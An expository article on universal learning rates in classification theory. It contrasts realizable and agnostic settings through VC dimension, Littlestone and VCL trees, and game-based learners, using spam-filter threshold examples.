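# Universal learning rates: how the realizable and agnostic settings differ

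## What does it mean to learn a class at a given rate?

A learning rate describes how quickly a learning algorithm's error falls as the amount of training data grows. In the classical theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began in the early 1970s and Leslie Valiant recast in 1984, a single bound on the error must hold for every possible source of data. A universal learning rate is a weaker guarantee. The error must still fall at the stated rate on every source, but the constants in the bound may depend on the source. Universal rates can therefore be much faster, and they are closer to practice, where someone training a classifier usually has one source of data and collects more of it.

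Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, found that only three rates are possible when some rule in a given class fits the data arbitrarily well: exponential, linear and arbitrarily slow. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, dropped that assumption and found four: exponential, nearly exponential, slightly faster than 1/√n, and arbitrarily slow. Both results use the same few definitions.

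### Examples, concepts and error

In spam filtering, for example, each message is a point x in an instance space X, and its label y is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. The learner receives n pairs (x, y) drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution P. It outputs a classifier ĥ, a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every message, including messages not in the training data. The error rate er(h) of a classifier h is the probability that h mislabels a fresh example drawn from P.

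Since the training data are random, so is ĥ. The expected error rate is the average of er(ĥ) over all possible samples of size n, and the learning curve plots this average against n. Practitioners estimate this curve by training on larger and larger sets from one source and testing each classifier on held-out data.

To simplify the calculations, suppose the filter sees only a suspicion score x for each message and marks the message as spam if x is at least some cut-off t. Each value of t gives one function, called a threshold. The set of all thresholds is an example of a concept class, which in general is any set H of functions from X to the labels 0 and 1, fixed before the data arrive. The role of H is to state an assumption about P or to supply a standard of comparison. It does not restrict what the learner may output. A "proper" learner always outputs a member of H, while an "improper"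 learner may output any function, and several of the best known guarantees require an improper learner.

The Bayes classifier provides an absolute standard as well. It predicts 1 at x exactly when the probability of label 1 given x is at least one half, and no function has a lower error rate. It can still make mistakes. If 70 percent of the messages with a certain score are spam, it marks every message with that score as spam and is wrong about 30 percent of them. Computing the Bayes classifier requires P, which the learner does not have.

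### Realizable and agnostic learning

A distribution P is realizable when the infimum of er(h) over H is zero, so H need not contain a concept with zero error. Suppose the scores are positive whole numbers, score k has probability 2^(-k), and no message is ever spam. Every cut-off t then marks some legitimate mail as spam, so every threshold has positive error. But the error at cut-off t is 2^(1-t), which tends to zero as t grows, so this distribution is realizable for the class of thresholds.

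The realizability assumption is hard to believe for actual mail, if only because two people can label the same newsletter differently. The agnostic setting places no restriction on P. Zero error may then be impossible, so the learner is measured against the infimum of the error rates in H. The excess error is the learner's expected error rate minus this infimum. We write ex(n, P) for the excess error after n examples from P.

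Suppose the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the correct cut-off is 0.5, and each label is flipped with probability 0.1. The best threshold has error 0.1, and no other function beats it. A learner that chooses the cut-off 0.55 is wrong with probability 0.9 on the 5 percent of messages between the two cut-offs and with probability 0.1 elsewhere, so its total error is 0.14 and its excess error is 0.04.

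Excess error can also be negative. If there is no noise and spam consists of the messages with scores between 1/3 and 2/3, every threshold has error at least 1/3. A learner that fits intervals can get error close to zero, so its excess error is close to −1/3. Hanneke and Moran treat distributions like this, where some function outside H has lower error than any function H can approximate arbitrarily well, as comparatively easy.

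The agnostic setting includes every realizable distribution. On a realizable P, the infimum of the error over the class is zero, so excess error equals error. Any guarantee that covers all distributions therefore also covers the realizable ones, so a class's optimal rate in the agnostic setting is either the same as in the realizable setting or slower.

### Choosing the concept with the fewest training errors

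The most obvious learner is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which counts the mistakes that each concept in H makes on the training data and outputs any concept with the fewest. On realizable data, the minimum is zero with probability one, so ERM outputs a concept that agrees with every training example. ERM's success depends on how much the concepts' training error rates differ from their true error rates.

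For one concept h, chosen before the data arrive, this is a question about coin tosses. Each example is a toss that comes up "mistake" with probability er(h), and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the observed fraction of mistakes is off by more than ε:

probability of a deviation above ε ≤ 2·e^(−2ε²n).

With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 1.3 percent. But ERM picks its concept after seeing the data, so the training errors of all the concepts must be accurate at once. If H is finite, summing the bounds for its |H| concepts gives 2|H|·e^(−2ε²n). For 100 concepts and 1,000 examples, this sum exceeds 1 and is useless, but doubling the sample brings it below 1 percent. If every training error is within ε/2 of the true error rate, the output of ERM has an error rate within ε of the best in the class, because its training error is at most ε/2 too low and the best concept's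 is at most ε/2 too high.

For an infinite class the sum is infinite, but the argument can be adapted. The infinitely many thresholds produce only n + 1 different labellings on n distinct scores. The adapted argument depends on how many labellings H can produce on a finite set of points, which the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures.

### VC dimension and the uniform rates

A class shatters a finite set of points if its concepts produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if H shatters sets of every finite size. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single point but no pair, since no cut-off marks the lower score as spam but not the higher one. Intervals on the line have VC dimension 2. They can't shatter three points, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the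 middle one. Axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4. They can't shatter five points, because any rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point also contains whatever point remains.

VC dimension does not count parameters, though these examples might suggest that it does. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) give a family of rounded sine waves that has one parameter, the frequency, and infinite VC dimension.

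By Sauer's lemma, a class of finite VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d labellings on m points once m exceeds d + 1, where e is the base of natural logarithms. Rectangles, for example, produce at most about 2 × 10^11 of the 2^1000 conceivable labellings of 1,000 points. Because the bound grows only polynomially in m, its product with the exponentially small factor in Hoeffding's inequality still tends to zero. The relevant labellings depend on the sample, which takes some extra work to handle, but the argument then shows that ERM also succeeds for infinite classes of finite VC dimension.

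An infinite VC dimension makes uniform learning impossible. Suppose H shatters a set of 2m points, P is uniform over them, and the learner receives m examples. At least half the points are missing from the sample, and every labelling of those points is still consistent with some concept in H. Averaged over all labellings, a guess at an unseen point is wrong half the time. Some labelling therefore leaves the learner with an expected error of at least 1/4, and if the VC dimension is infinite, this construction works for every m.

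These two arguments lead to a dichotomy in each setting. For realizable distributions, Bousquet and colleagues give the optimal worst-case error as order min(d/n, 1). Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues had proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that no learner can do better than order d/n. In the agnostic setting, the optimal worst-case excess error for finite d is of order √(d/n), or n^(-1/2) for fixed d. In both settings, if the VC dimension is infinite, the worst-case error stays bounded away from zero as n grows.

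ERM reaches the optimal order in the agnostic case. Hanneke and Xu (2025) recount in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* that, in the realizable case, ERM's uniform guarantee is worse than d/n by a factor of log(n/d). Improper learners can remove that factor, but proper learners in general cannot.

Intermediate amounts of error in the class give rates between d/n and √(d/n). *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) constructs a single learner whose excess error is at most a constant times √(Ld/n) + d/n, apart from terms for the confidence level, where L is the lowest error rate in H. No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the expression is 0.001 when L = 0 and 0.011 when L = 0.1. The constant in the theorem is 200 million, so the formula shows how the error scales but not how large it actually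 is.

### A different worst distribution for every sample size

All of these rates are uniform, meaning that the same constants hold for all distributions. This is the PAC (probably approximately correct) model. A very small example shows its weakness as a description of learning curves.

Suppose a fraction p of all messages carry a rare kind of attachment, and everything else is legitimate mail. H has two concepts, one that marks the rare messages as spam and one that lets them through. A learner that has seen no rare message needs a default. Suppose it lets them through, but they are spam. The learner makes errors only if none of its n examples was rare, which has probability (1 − p)^n, and its error rate is then p. The expected error is therefore p(1 − p)^n.

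| | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.0000027 | about 10^(-47) |
| p = 0.01 | 0.0090 | 0.0037 | 0.00000043 |
| p = 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.00090 | 0.00037 |
| largest value over all p | 0.035 | 0.0037 | 0.00037 |

For every fixed p, the error falls exponentially in n. The bottom row, which gives the largest error over all p, falls only tenfold each time n grows tenfold. This maximum occurs at p = 1/(n + 1), where the error is about 0.37/n, so the worst p shrinks as the sample grows. Changing the default does not help, because the rare messages could equally well be legitimate. The uniform rate for this class of two concepts is therefore 1/n, even though no single distribution in the family has a learning curve that falls at that rate.

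Label noise produces the slower rate in the same way. Suppose all messages are identical and each is spam with probability either 1/2 + γ or 1/2 − γ, and the learner must find out which. A learner that chooses wrongly has excess error 2γ. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote over the training labels is wrong with probability at most e^(−2γ²n), so for each fixed γ the excess error again falls exponentially. But γ may shrink with n. At γ = 1/(2√n), the bound on the excess error is about 0.61/√n, and the majority vote is close to the best any learner can do. A standard lemma on biased coins, which Hanneke and Moran use for a related purpose, implies that for n of 7 or more, every learner has excess error above 0.016/√n on at least one of the two distributions. These near-ties lead to larger excess error than the hard cases without noise, which are events just rare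 enough to be missing from a sample of size n.

In *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves*, Bousquet, Moran and colleagues (2022) trace this criticism of the uniform theory to András Antos and Gábor Lugosi, who pointed out in the 1990s that the distribution that gives the largest error may be different for each n. A uniform rate describes the upper envelope of all the learning curves, and the envelope's shape can differ from that of every individual curve.

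### Constants that may depend on the distribution

The definitions of the two kinds of rate differ in the order of their quantifiers. Let R be a rate function, which is a function of n that tends to zero.

- **Uniform:** there is a learner, and there are constants C, c > 0, such that for every P and every n, ex(n, P) ≤ C·R(cn).
- **Universal:** there is a learner such that for every P there are constants C, c > 0 for which ex(n, P) ≤ C·R(cn) at every n.

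In both the uniform and universal definitions, the learner is chosen before P. If it could be chosen after P, the problem would be trivial, because the learner could ignore the data and always output a nearly optimal function for that P. The constants C and c may depend on P in the universal definition but not in the uniform one. In the rare-attachment example, the error is at most p·e^(−pn), so the universal definition holds with R(n) = e^(-n) and C = c = p. The uniform definition fails at this rate because no positive c works for every p.

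The constant C stretches the curve vertically and c stretches it horizontally. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) notes that C alone is enough for a polynomial rate such as 1/n, because stretching n by a factor c is the same as multiplying the whole bound by 1/c. Exponential rates also need c, which lets e^(−n) and e^(−n/1000) count as the same rate even though no constant multiple of e^(−n) stays above e^(−n/1000). Whatever the constants, the definition still separates an exponential curve from 1/n, and 1/n from 1/√n.

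Saying that a rate is the best possible requires a matching lower bound. The definitions, which Hanneke and Moran carried over from the realizable theory, are these:

- H is **learnable at rate R** if some learner satisfies the universal condition above.
- H is **not learnable faster than R** if for every learner there is a distribution P, with constants C, c > 0, for which ex(n, P) ≥ C·R(cn) at infinitely many n.
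- H is learnable with **optimal rate R** if both statements hold.
- H **requires arbitrarily slow rates** if, for every R that tends to zero, H is not learnable faster than R.

In the realizable setting, P ranges only over realizable distributions, and excess error becomes error. Hanneke and Moran define the lower bound slightly more strictly, requiring C and c to be fixed before the learner. This makes little practical difference, because the lower bounds that Bousquet and colleagues proved already hold with constants of that kind. A class that requires arbitrarily slow rates is still learnable in the limit, but the speed can't be guaranteed in advance. Under the theory's mild technical conditions, some learners have expected error that tends to that of the Bayes classifier on every P, so their excess error tends to a limit of zero or below.

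The lower bound is harder to prove than the upper bound. In the uniform theory, one can choose a different bad distribution for each n. In the table, for example, p = 0.01 works well for this purpose at n = 100 but not at n = 1,000. For a universal lower bound, one must choose a single distribution P, which can depend on the learner but not on n, and which keeps the error high at infinitely many sample sizes. To force a rate of 1/n, P must contain difficulties at ever smaller scales, so that some remain unresolved however large the sample is.

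Every finite class is learnable at rate e^(-n), even agnostically. Fix P, and let γ be the gap between the lowest error rate in H and the next lowest. ERM outputs a suboptimal concept only if some concept's training error differs from its true error rate by at least γ/2, and by Hoeffding's inequality this has probability at most 2|H|·e^(−γ²n/2). The rate therefore holds with C = 2|H| and c = γ²/2. Shrinking γ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes c a hundred times smaller, which is why the uniform rate for the same class can be as slow as 1/√n. In an infinite class, error rates can approach the infimum with no gap, and then this argument gives no bound.

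## Which rates are possible when the class fits the data perfectly?

In the realizable setting some infinite classes also have exponential rates, though many do not. Bousquet and colleagues proved that exactly one of the following is true of every class with at least three concepts:

- The optimal rate is e^(-n).
- The optimal rate is 1/n.
- The class requires arbitrarily slow rates.

For example, no class has an optimal rate of 1/√n, 1/n² or e^(−√n). The condition on the number of concepts only excludes trivial cases. If H contains a single concept, the learner can output it without any data, and if H contains one concept and its exact opposite, one example is enough to tell which is correct.

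### Whole-number and real-valued cut-offs

Suppose the spam filter's scores and cut-offs are positive whole numbers. A simple learner uses the lowest score among the spam in its training data as its cut-off, and lets everything through if it has seen no spam. Fix a realizable distribution that includes spam, and let p be the probability of the lowest score that spam can have. Once the sample contains a message with this score, the learner's cut-off makes no errors. The expected error is therefore at most (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially. If the distribution includes no spam, the learner never makes an error.

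Now let the scores be uniform between 0 and 1, with a correct cut-off of 0.5. The same learner misclassifies spam that scores between 0.5 and the lowest spam score in the sample. This gap averages about 1/(n + 1), which is 0.0099 for 100 examples and 0.0010 for 1,000. A learner that always guesses 0.5 would do better here, but it would fail when the correct cut-off is different. For every learner, some realizable distribution keeps the error at order 1/n for infinitely many n.

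Schuurmans discovered this distinction in *Characterizing Rational Versus Exponential Learning Curves* (1997). David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro had seen error fall exponentially in experiments, while the uniform theory guaranteed only 1/n. Schuurmans studied chains, which are classes where, for any two concepts, one assigns label 1 to every point that the other does. Thresholds form a chain, because a lower cut-off marks as spam every message that a higher one does. A chain has VC dimension at most 1, so its rate is never slower than 1/n.

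Whether a chain can be learned faster than at a linear rate depends on its density. A chain is somewhere dense if it has an infinite subset in which a third concept lies between any two, and otherwise it is nowhere dense. Schuurmans proved that a chain has exponential rates exactly when it is nowhere dense. The whole-number cut-offs form a nowhere dense chain because only finitely many of them lie between any two. The real cut-offs are dense, and so are the rational cut-offs, so even a countable class can be limited to a linear rate.

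For somewhere dense chains in general, Schuurmans could only exclude rates faster than n^(−(1+ε)), for every ε > 0, and needed extra conditions to get exactly 1/n. The definition of density also relies on an ordering of the concepts, which rectangles and most other classes do not have. Schuurmans asked whether some general property separates the classes with exponential rates from those with linear rates. Bousquet and colleagues answered with two kinds of infinite tree.

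### Littlestone trees

Nick Littlestone studied the finite version of these trees in the 1980s, in work on learners that predict one label at a time and then see the correct one. A Littlestone tree has a point of X at its root, with two edges leading down from it, labelled 0 and 1. Each edge leads to another point of X, the two points may be different, and the tree continues in this way. It is a Littlestone tree for H if, for every finite path from the root, some concept in H gives each point on the path the label of the edge that the path takes next.

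For a tree of depth two, take thresholds on the real line and put 1/2 at the root. Below the edge labelled 1, where the cut-off is at most 1/2, put 1/4. Below the edge labelled 0, put 3/4. There are four paths:

| Label of 1/2 | Next point | Its label | A matching cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 0.9 |

An opponent can use the tree to force mistakes. The opponent presents the root, waits for the learner's prediction, declares the other label correct, then follows the edge with that label and repeats the process at the next node. Some concept in H still agrees with all the labels so far, so with a tree of depth d the opponent can force d mistakes in a row. The largest possible depth of such a tree is called the Littlestone dimension of H.

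If H shatters d points, it also has a Littlestone tree of depth d, with the first point at the root, the second at both nodes of the next level, and so on. But a tree can be much deeper than the size of the largest shattered set, because the point at each node may depend on the labels so far. Thresholds on the real line shatter no pair of points, but they have an infinite Littlestone tree in which each new point halves the range of cut-offs that remain.

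In an infinite tree, only the finite paths need matching concepts. For example, one path gives 1/2 the label 0 and then gives 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and all later points the label 1. Each finite part of this path has a matching cut-off slightly above 1/2, but the whole path has none, since the cut-off would have to be above 1/2 and also no greater than 1/2.

Any somewhere dense chain has an infinite Littlestone tree. Between any two concepts in the dense subset lie two more, strictly between them, and the root can be any point where these inner two disagree. The lower inner concept and all concepts below it give the root label 0, and the upper inner concept and all concepts above it give it label 1. Both groups contain dense subsets, so repeating this step produces every later level. The 2021 theorem therefore includes Schuurmans's result, and it improves the lower bound for these chains to 1/n in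 every case.

### Trees of every finite depth are not enough

Thresholds on the positive whole numbers have Littlestone trees of every finite depth. For depth three, put 4 at the root, 2 and 6 on the next level, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 below them. The eight paths match the cut-offs 1 to 8. A root of 8 gives a tree of depth four, a root of 16 gives depth five, and so on, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

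However, no single tree is infinite. Suppose the root is 1,000. Label 1 means that the cut-off is at most 1,000, which leaves only 1,000 concepts. Different paths of the same length need different concepts, so k more levels below this edge need at least 2^k concepts. Since 2^10 = 1,024, at most nine more levels fit. A larger root allows a deeper tree, but label 1 always leaves finitely many concepts, so every tree must end. The deeper trees have different roots, so extending one tree cannot produce them all.

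Thresholds on all the integers need one more step, because both labels at the root leave infinitely many cut-offs. The label 1 at the root x leaves the cut-offs up to x, and the label 0 at any lower point y then leaves only the finitely many between y and x. Fixing the first two levels therefore limits the tree to a finite depth, so this class also has an exponential rate.

*From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every class, whether the class has an infinite Littlestone tree. Arguments that such a tree does or does not exist must therefore be found class by class.

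### VCL trees and the full criterion

A VCL tree (for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone) has a set of points at each node instead of a single point. The root has one point, and every other node has one more point than its parent. A node with k points has 2^k edges below it, one for each labelling of those points. For every finite path, some concept in H must again match all the labels along it.

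Intervals on the line have a VCL tree of depth two. The root holds 5. If 5 has label 1, the next node holds 3 and 7, and the intervals [4, 6], [2, 6], [4, 8] and [2, 8] give the four labellings of those points. If 5 has label 0, the next node holds 6 and 7, and the intervals [1, 2], [6, 6.5], [6.5, 7] and [6, 7] give the four labellings. The tree cannot have a third level, because each node there would hold three points and intervals cannot shatter three points. In general, a class of VC dimension d has no VCL tree deeper than d.

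Every infinite VCL tree contains an infinite Littlestone tree: keep one point from each node and follow only the edges that give the node's other points the label 0. The criterion that Bousquet and colleagues proved therefore covers every class of at least three concepts exactly once:

| Infinite Littlestone tree? | Infinite VCL tree? | Optimal realizable rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | e^(-n) |
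| Yes | No | 1/n |
| Yes | Yes | arbitrarily slow |

The proof constructs a learner that reaches the stated rate when there is no tree. When there is a tree, the proof uses it to construct a hard distribution for any given learner.

The class of all functions on an infinite set has an infinite VCL tree. On the whole numbers, for example, the tree can have 1 at the root, 2 and 3 in both nodes of the next level, then 4, 5 and 6, and so on. This works because the class contains a function for every possible labelling. A learner can memorize the label of each number it sees and guess the rest, so its error depends on the total probability of the unseen numbers. If the number k has probability 1/(k(k + 1)), this unseen probability is about 0.89/√n. If the probabilities are proportional to k^(−1.1), it falls roughly like n^(−0.09), so a thousand times more data reduces it by slightly less than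 half. It falls even more slowly for other distributions, and no single rate holds for all of them.

Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi had already shown that arbitrarily slow rates are unavoidable if H shatters every finite part of some infinite set. An infinite VCL tree is a weaker condition. Bousquet and colleagues show this with a tree in which every node has its own points and each infinite path defines one concept. The concept gives the points on its path the labels that the path prescribes and labels all other points 0. Two points from different nodes can't take all four labellings, because one of them can have label 1 only if the path passes through its node, and that fixes the other point's label. Every shattered set of two or more points therefore lies inside one finite node, so no infinite set has all its finite parts shattered, but the class still requires arbitrarily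 slow rates.

### Fast universal rates with infinite VC dimension

A class of finite VC dimension has no infinite VCL tree, so its universal rate is at worst 1/n. Some classes of infinite VC dimension also have no infinite VCL tree. In one example, the instance space consists of disjoint blocks, with k points in block k. Each concept assigns 1 to some subset of a single block and 0 to everything else. These concepts produce all 2^k labellings of block k for every k, so the VC dimension is infinite and no uniform guarantee is possible.

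But this class of finite cubes has no infinite Littlestone tree. If the root is in block k, the label 1 leaves only 2^(k−1) concepts, so the tree below that label must be finite. A learner can reach the exponential rate by memorizing the points it has seen with label 1 and predicting 0 everywhere else. On a realizable distribution, all the points with label 1 lie in one block, so there are finitely many of them. If the rarest has probability p, the expected error is at most (1 − p)^n. This block stays fixed as n grows, while the uniform theory allows the distribution to move to a larger block for each sample size.

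Less artificial classes behave the same way. Suppose a filter counts the links and capital letters in each message, and H contains every rule for which increasing either count never changes the label from spam to legitimate. This class shatters the pairs of counts (1, m), (2, m − 1), …, (m, 1), because no pair is at least as large as another in both counts. Since m can be any positive integer, the VC dimension is infinite. Yet the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, even with more than two counts, as Hanneke and Moran recall from the 2021 work.

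Whole-number data also speed up learning for halfspaces, the regions on one side of a line, plane or hyperplane. On real-valued data, halfspaces have an infinite Littlestone tree and a linear rate. Bousquet and colleagues proved that the rate is exponential when the features are whole numbers and the weights are positive. The uniform theory gives 1/n in both cases because the VC dimension is finite.

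A class with infinite VC dimension can also have a linear rate. For example, let the domain be the disjoint union of the real line and the blocks, and let H contain the thresholds on the line and the concepts of the finite cubes, with each concept equal to 0 outside its own part of the domain. The thresholds give H an infinite Littlestone tree. But H has no infinite VCL tree. If the root of a VCL tree is a real number, only thresholds label it 1, and if the root is in a block, only finitely many concepts label it 1. In either case, the concepts that label the root 1 form a class of finite VC dimension, so the tree must end.

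The same classes can therefore rank in opposite orders under the two theories. Real thresholds have a uniform rate of 1/n, while the finite cubes are not uniformly learnable. Under universal rates, however, the cubes are easier because their rate is exponential, which is faster than the linear rate for thresholds.

### Constants that depend only on the concept

In 1994, Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai proposed a different relaxation of the uniform model, called nonuniform learning. For each concept h in H, the learner's error must tend to zero uniformly over all distributions on which h has zero error, so the speed may depend on h but not on how the points are distributed. Benedek and Itai proved that this is possible exactly when H is a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension.

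| Class | VC dimension | Uniform rate | Nonuniformly learnable? | Universal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the whole numbers | 1 | 1/n | yes | e^(-n) |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | 1/n | yes | 1/n |
| Finite cubes | infinite | none | yes | e^(-n) |
| Finite cubes and real thresholds | infinite | none | yes | 1/n |
| Hidden number | infinite | none | no | e^(-n) |
| Polynomial classifiers | infinite | none | yes | arbitrarily slow |
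| All functions on the whole numbers | infinite | none | no | arbitrarily slow |

Bousquet and colleagues constructed the hidden-number class, in which each concept corresponds to a real number y. The examples are finite lists of real numbers, and a list has label 1 if it contains y. One list with label 1 leaves only finitely many candidates for y, so there is no infinite Littlestone tree and the rate is exponential. But any infinite set of these concepts has infinite VC dimension. For any m, we can construct m lists that the set shatters by giving 2^m of its numbers different strings of m binary digits and putting a number on list i if its ith digit is 1. Because the real numbers are uncountable, if the hidden-number class is a union of countably many classes, at least one of them contains infinitely many concepts and so has infinite VC dimension. The hidden-number class is therefore not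 nonuniformly learnable.

The reverse happens with polynomial classifiers on the real line, which predict 1 wherever some polynomial is positive. *Marginal-Nonuniform PAC Learnability* (Hanneke, Moran and Thiessen, 2025) uses polynomials to illustrate nonuniform learning, since a target of degree 2 is easier to learn than one of degree 10. The polynomials of each degree form a class of finite VC dimension, so the whole class is nonuniformly learnable. But every labelling of a finite set of points matches some polynomial classifier, so the whole class has an infinite VCL tree and its universal rates are arbitrarily slow.

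These two facts about polynomials are compatible because realizability is weaker than having a concept with zero error. Suppose the points are whole numbers and exactly the even ones have label 1. A polynomial changes sign only finitely often, so no polynomial classifier labels all of them correctly. But polynomials of increasing degree can match more and more of the labels, so the infimum of their error rates is zero. The universal guarantee must cover this distribution, but Benedek and Itai's guarantee does not.

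*Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* (2026) distinguishes four models, in which the rate may depend on the target concept, on the marginal (the distribution of the unlabelled points), on both or on neither. Universal learning allows both. Hanneke and colleagues proved that no infinite class, not even thresholds on the whole numbers, has an exponential rate if the rate may depend only on the marginal. In the bound (1 − p)^n for those thresholds, p is the probability of the lowest spam score. The cut-off determines which score that is, and the marginal determines how often it occurs. Even if one of them is fixed, the other can make p as small as 1/n.

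## How can a learner reach the exponential and linear rates?

The learners in the examples so far relied on the structure of one class, such as the order of the cut-offs. To prove their theorem, Bousquet and colleagues needed a construction that works for every class that lacks the relevant infinite tree. ERM can be arbitrarily slow on some classes with exponential rates, so they built their learners from the theory of infinite games.

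### A game about labels

The first step is to set probability aside and return to online learning, in which an opponent reveals each label only after the learner has predicted it. After every round, some concept in H must agree with all the labels so far, but the opponent doesn't have to choose a concept in advance. The aim is a learner that makes only finitely many mistakes on every such sequence.

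Bousquet and colleagues derive this learner from a slightly different game. In each round, the opponent names a point and the learner labels it. The learner wins as soon as no concept in H agrees with all the labels, and the opponent wins if this never happens.

The opponent has a winning strategy exactly when H has an infinite Littlestone tree. Given such a tree, the opponent follows the path determined by the learner's answers and presents the point at each node. After every round, some concept in H agrees with all the answers so far.

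If H has no such tree, the learner has a winning strategy. In some infinite games neither player has one, but David Gale and Frank Stewart proved in 1953 that one player must have one if either player can win only after finitely many rounds, as is true of the learner here. Suppose the learner has no winning strategy. Then the opponent can name a point after which the learner still has none, whichever label the learner chooses. Otherwise the learner could answer every point with a label that leaves it a winning strategy, so it would have had one from the start. By repeating this step, the opponent keeps the game going forever and wins.

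To predict labels, the learner runs this game in the background. For each new point, it predicts the opposite of the label the winning strategy would give. The game advances by one round only when the prediction is wrong, because the correct label is then the one the strategy gives. After finitely many rounds, the winning strategy would produce labels that match no concept. Online learning forbids such labels, so the learner must stop making mistakes before that point.

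### Littlestone dimensions beyond the finite numbers

The Gale–Stewart theorem does not specify which label to answer, but Littlestone had already given an explicit rule for classes of finite Littlestone dimension d. At every point, at least one of the two labels leaves a class of lower dimension, because if both left classes with trees of depth d, joining these trees below the point would give a tree of depth d + 1. The winning strategy answers with a label that lowers the dimension, so the learner predicts the label that leaves the higher dimension. This rule, Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm, makes at most d mistakes because every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one.

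Thresholds on the positive whole numbers have infinite Littlestone dimension, so this comparison can fail. Bousquet and colleagues therefore measure the dimension with ordinals, which continue after all the whole numbers with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. For example, a sequence can step down from ω to any whole number, such as a million, but it then has only finitely many steps left.

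A finite Littlestone tree has rank 0 if no further level can be added to it. Otherwise, its rank is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all the trees that extend it by one level. The ordinal Littlestone dimension of H is the rank of the empty tree, and it equals the usual Littlestone dimension whenever that is finite. For thresholds on the positive whole numbers, the dimension is ω, because the choice of root limits how deep the tree can grow. For thresholds on all the integers, it is ω + 1, because the depth is limited only once the first two levels are chosen. A class with an infinite Littlestone tree has no ordinal dimension.

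In every class without an infinite tree, at least one label at each point lowers the ordinal, so Littlestone's rule still works. In the spam filter example with whole-number scores, suppose an opponent makes every prediction wrong. A set of m consecutive cut-offs has dimension d, the largest whole number for which 2^d ≤ m.

| Score | Dimension after label 1 | Dimension after label 0 | Prediction | Cut-offs left after the mistake |
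|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | ω | 0 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 300 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 to 300 |
| 200 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 201 to 300 |
| 220 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 201 to 220 |

The first mistake lowers the dimension from ω to 9, so at most nine more can follow. If the opponent had started with a score of one million, the first mistake would have lowered the dimension to 19. The number of mistakes is always finite, but no bound fixed in advance covers every sequence. The simpler learner from the previous section, which uses the lowest spam score so far as its cut-off, also makes finitely many mistakes, but it can make 1,000 if the scores 1,000, 999, 998 and so on arrive in that order and all are spam.

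For some classes, a direct argument can replace the game. Suppose a filter gives positive weights to the numbers of links and capital letters and marks a message as spam if the weighted sum reaches a cut-off. A cautious learner can predict spam only for messages that every such filter consistent with the data must mark as spam. These are the messages whose counts are both at least as large as those of some weighted average of the earlier spam messages. The learner's only mistakes are spam messages that it lets through, and each of these is lower than each earlier spam message in at least one count. If there were infinitely many mistakes, Ramsey's theorem would give an infinite subsequence in which the same count falls at every step, which is impossible for whole numbers. Bousquet and colleagues use this argument to show that halfspaces with positive weights have no infinite Littlestone tree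 on whole-number data.

### Why finitely many mistakes do not give a rate

Suppose the examples come from a realizable distribution P. With probability one, every finite sample matches some concept in H. This is because a concept with error rate at most ε disagrees with at least one of the first t examples with probability at most tε, and ε can be arbitrarily small. The random examples therefore satisfy the rules of online learning, so the game learner makes only finitely many mistakes on them.

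Let T be the position of the last mistake. After T the classifier never changes, and its error rate is zero, because a classifier with a positive error rate would eventually make another mistake. The probability that the classifier still has positive error after t examples is therefore at most the probability that T is larger than t. This probability tends to zero as t grows, but the argument gives no bound on how fast.

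A deliberately bad learner for whole-number scores illustrates the problem. It records the score k of the first message and reverses the game learner's predictions until it has seen k messages. This adds at most k mistakes, so the total is still finite on every sequence. Suppose all mail is legitimate and score k has probability 1/(k(k + 1)). The game learner would let everything through, so the bad learner marks everything as spam until it has seen k messages. After n messages, it is still doing this with probability 1/(n + 1), which is therefore its expected error, even though the class has an exponential rate. If high scores are more common, its error falls even more slowly.

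### Batches, a held-out test and a majority vote

Suppose for now that the learner knows a batch size b that is usually large enough. It can split the sample into batches of b examples, train a classifier on each and take a majority vote. In the example above, the bad learner has an expected error of 1/901 after 900 messages. If it instead trains on 100 separate batches of nine messages, each classifier is wrong with probability 1/10, but the probability that at least half are wrong is below 10^(-22).

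A suitable batch size depends on P, so the learner has to find one from the data. Hanneke and Moran describe the procedure as follows:

1. Split the sample into two halves of m = n/2 examples each.
2. For every b from 1 to m, cut the first half into m/b batches and run the game learner on each one.
3. Test all the classifiers on the second half, and choose the smallest b for which at least nine tenths of them make no mistake.
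4. Output the majority vote of the classifiers for this b.

The original version accepts a batch size when fewer than a quarter of its classifiers make a mistake, but the argument is the same. Let b* be a batch size at which the game learner has zero error with probability at least 0.99, and let N = m/b* be the number of batches of that size. By Chernoff's inequality, which is sharper than Hoeffding's for probabilities near 0 or 1, the chance that more than a tenth of the N classifiers have positive error is at most e^(−0.14N). With 100 batches, this is less than one in a million. Since N is proportional to n, the bound falls exponentially as the sample grows.

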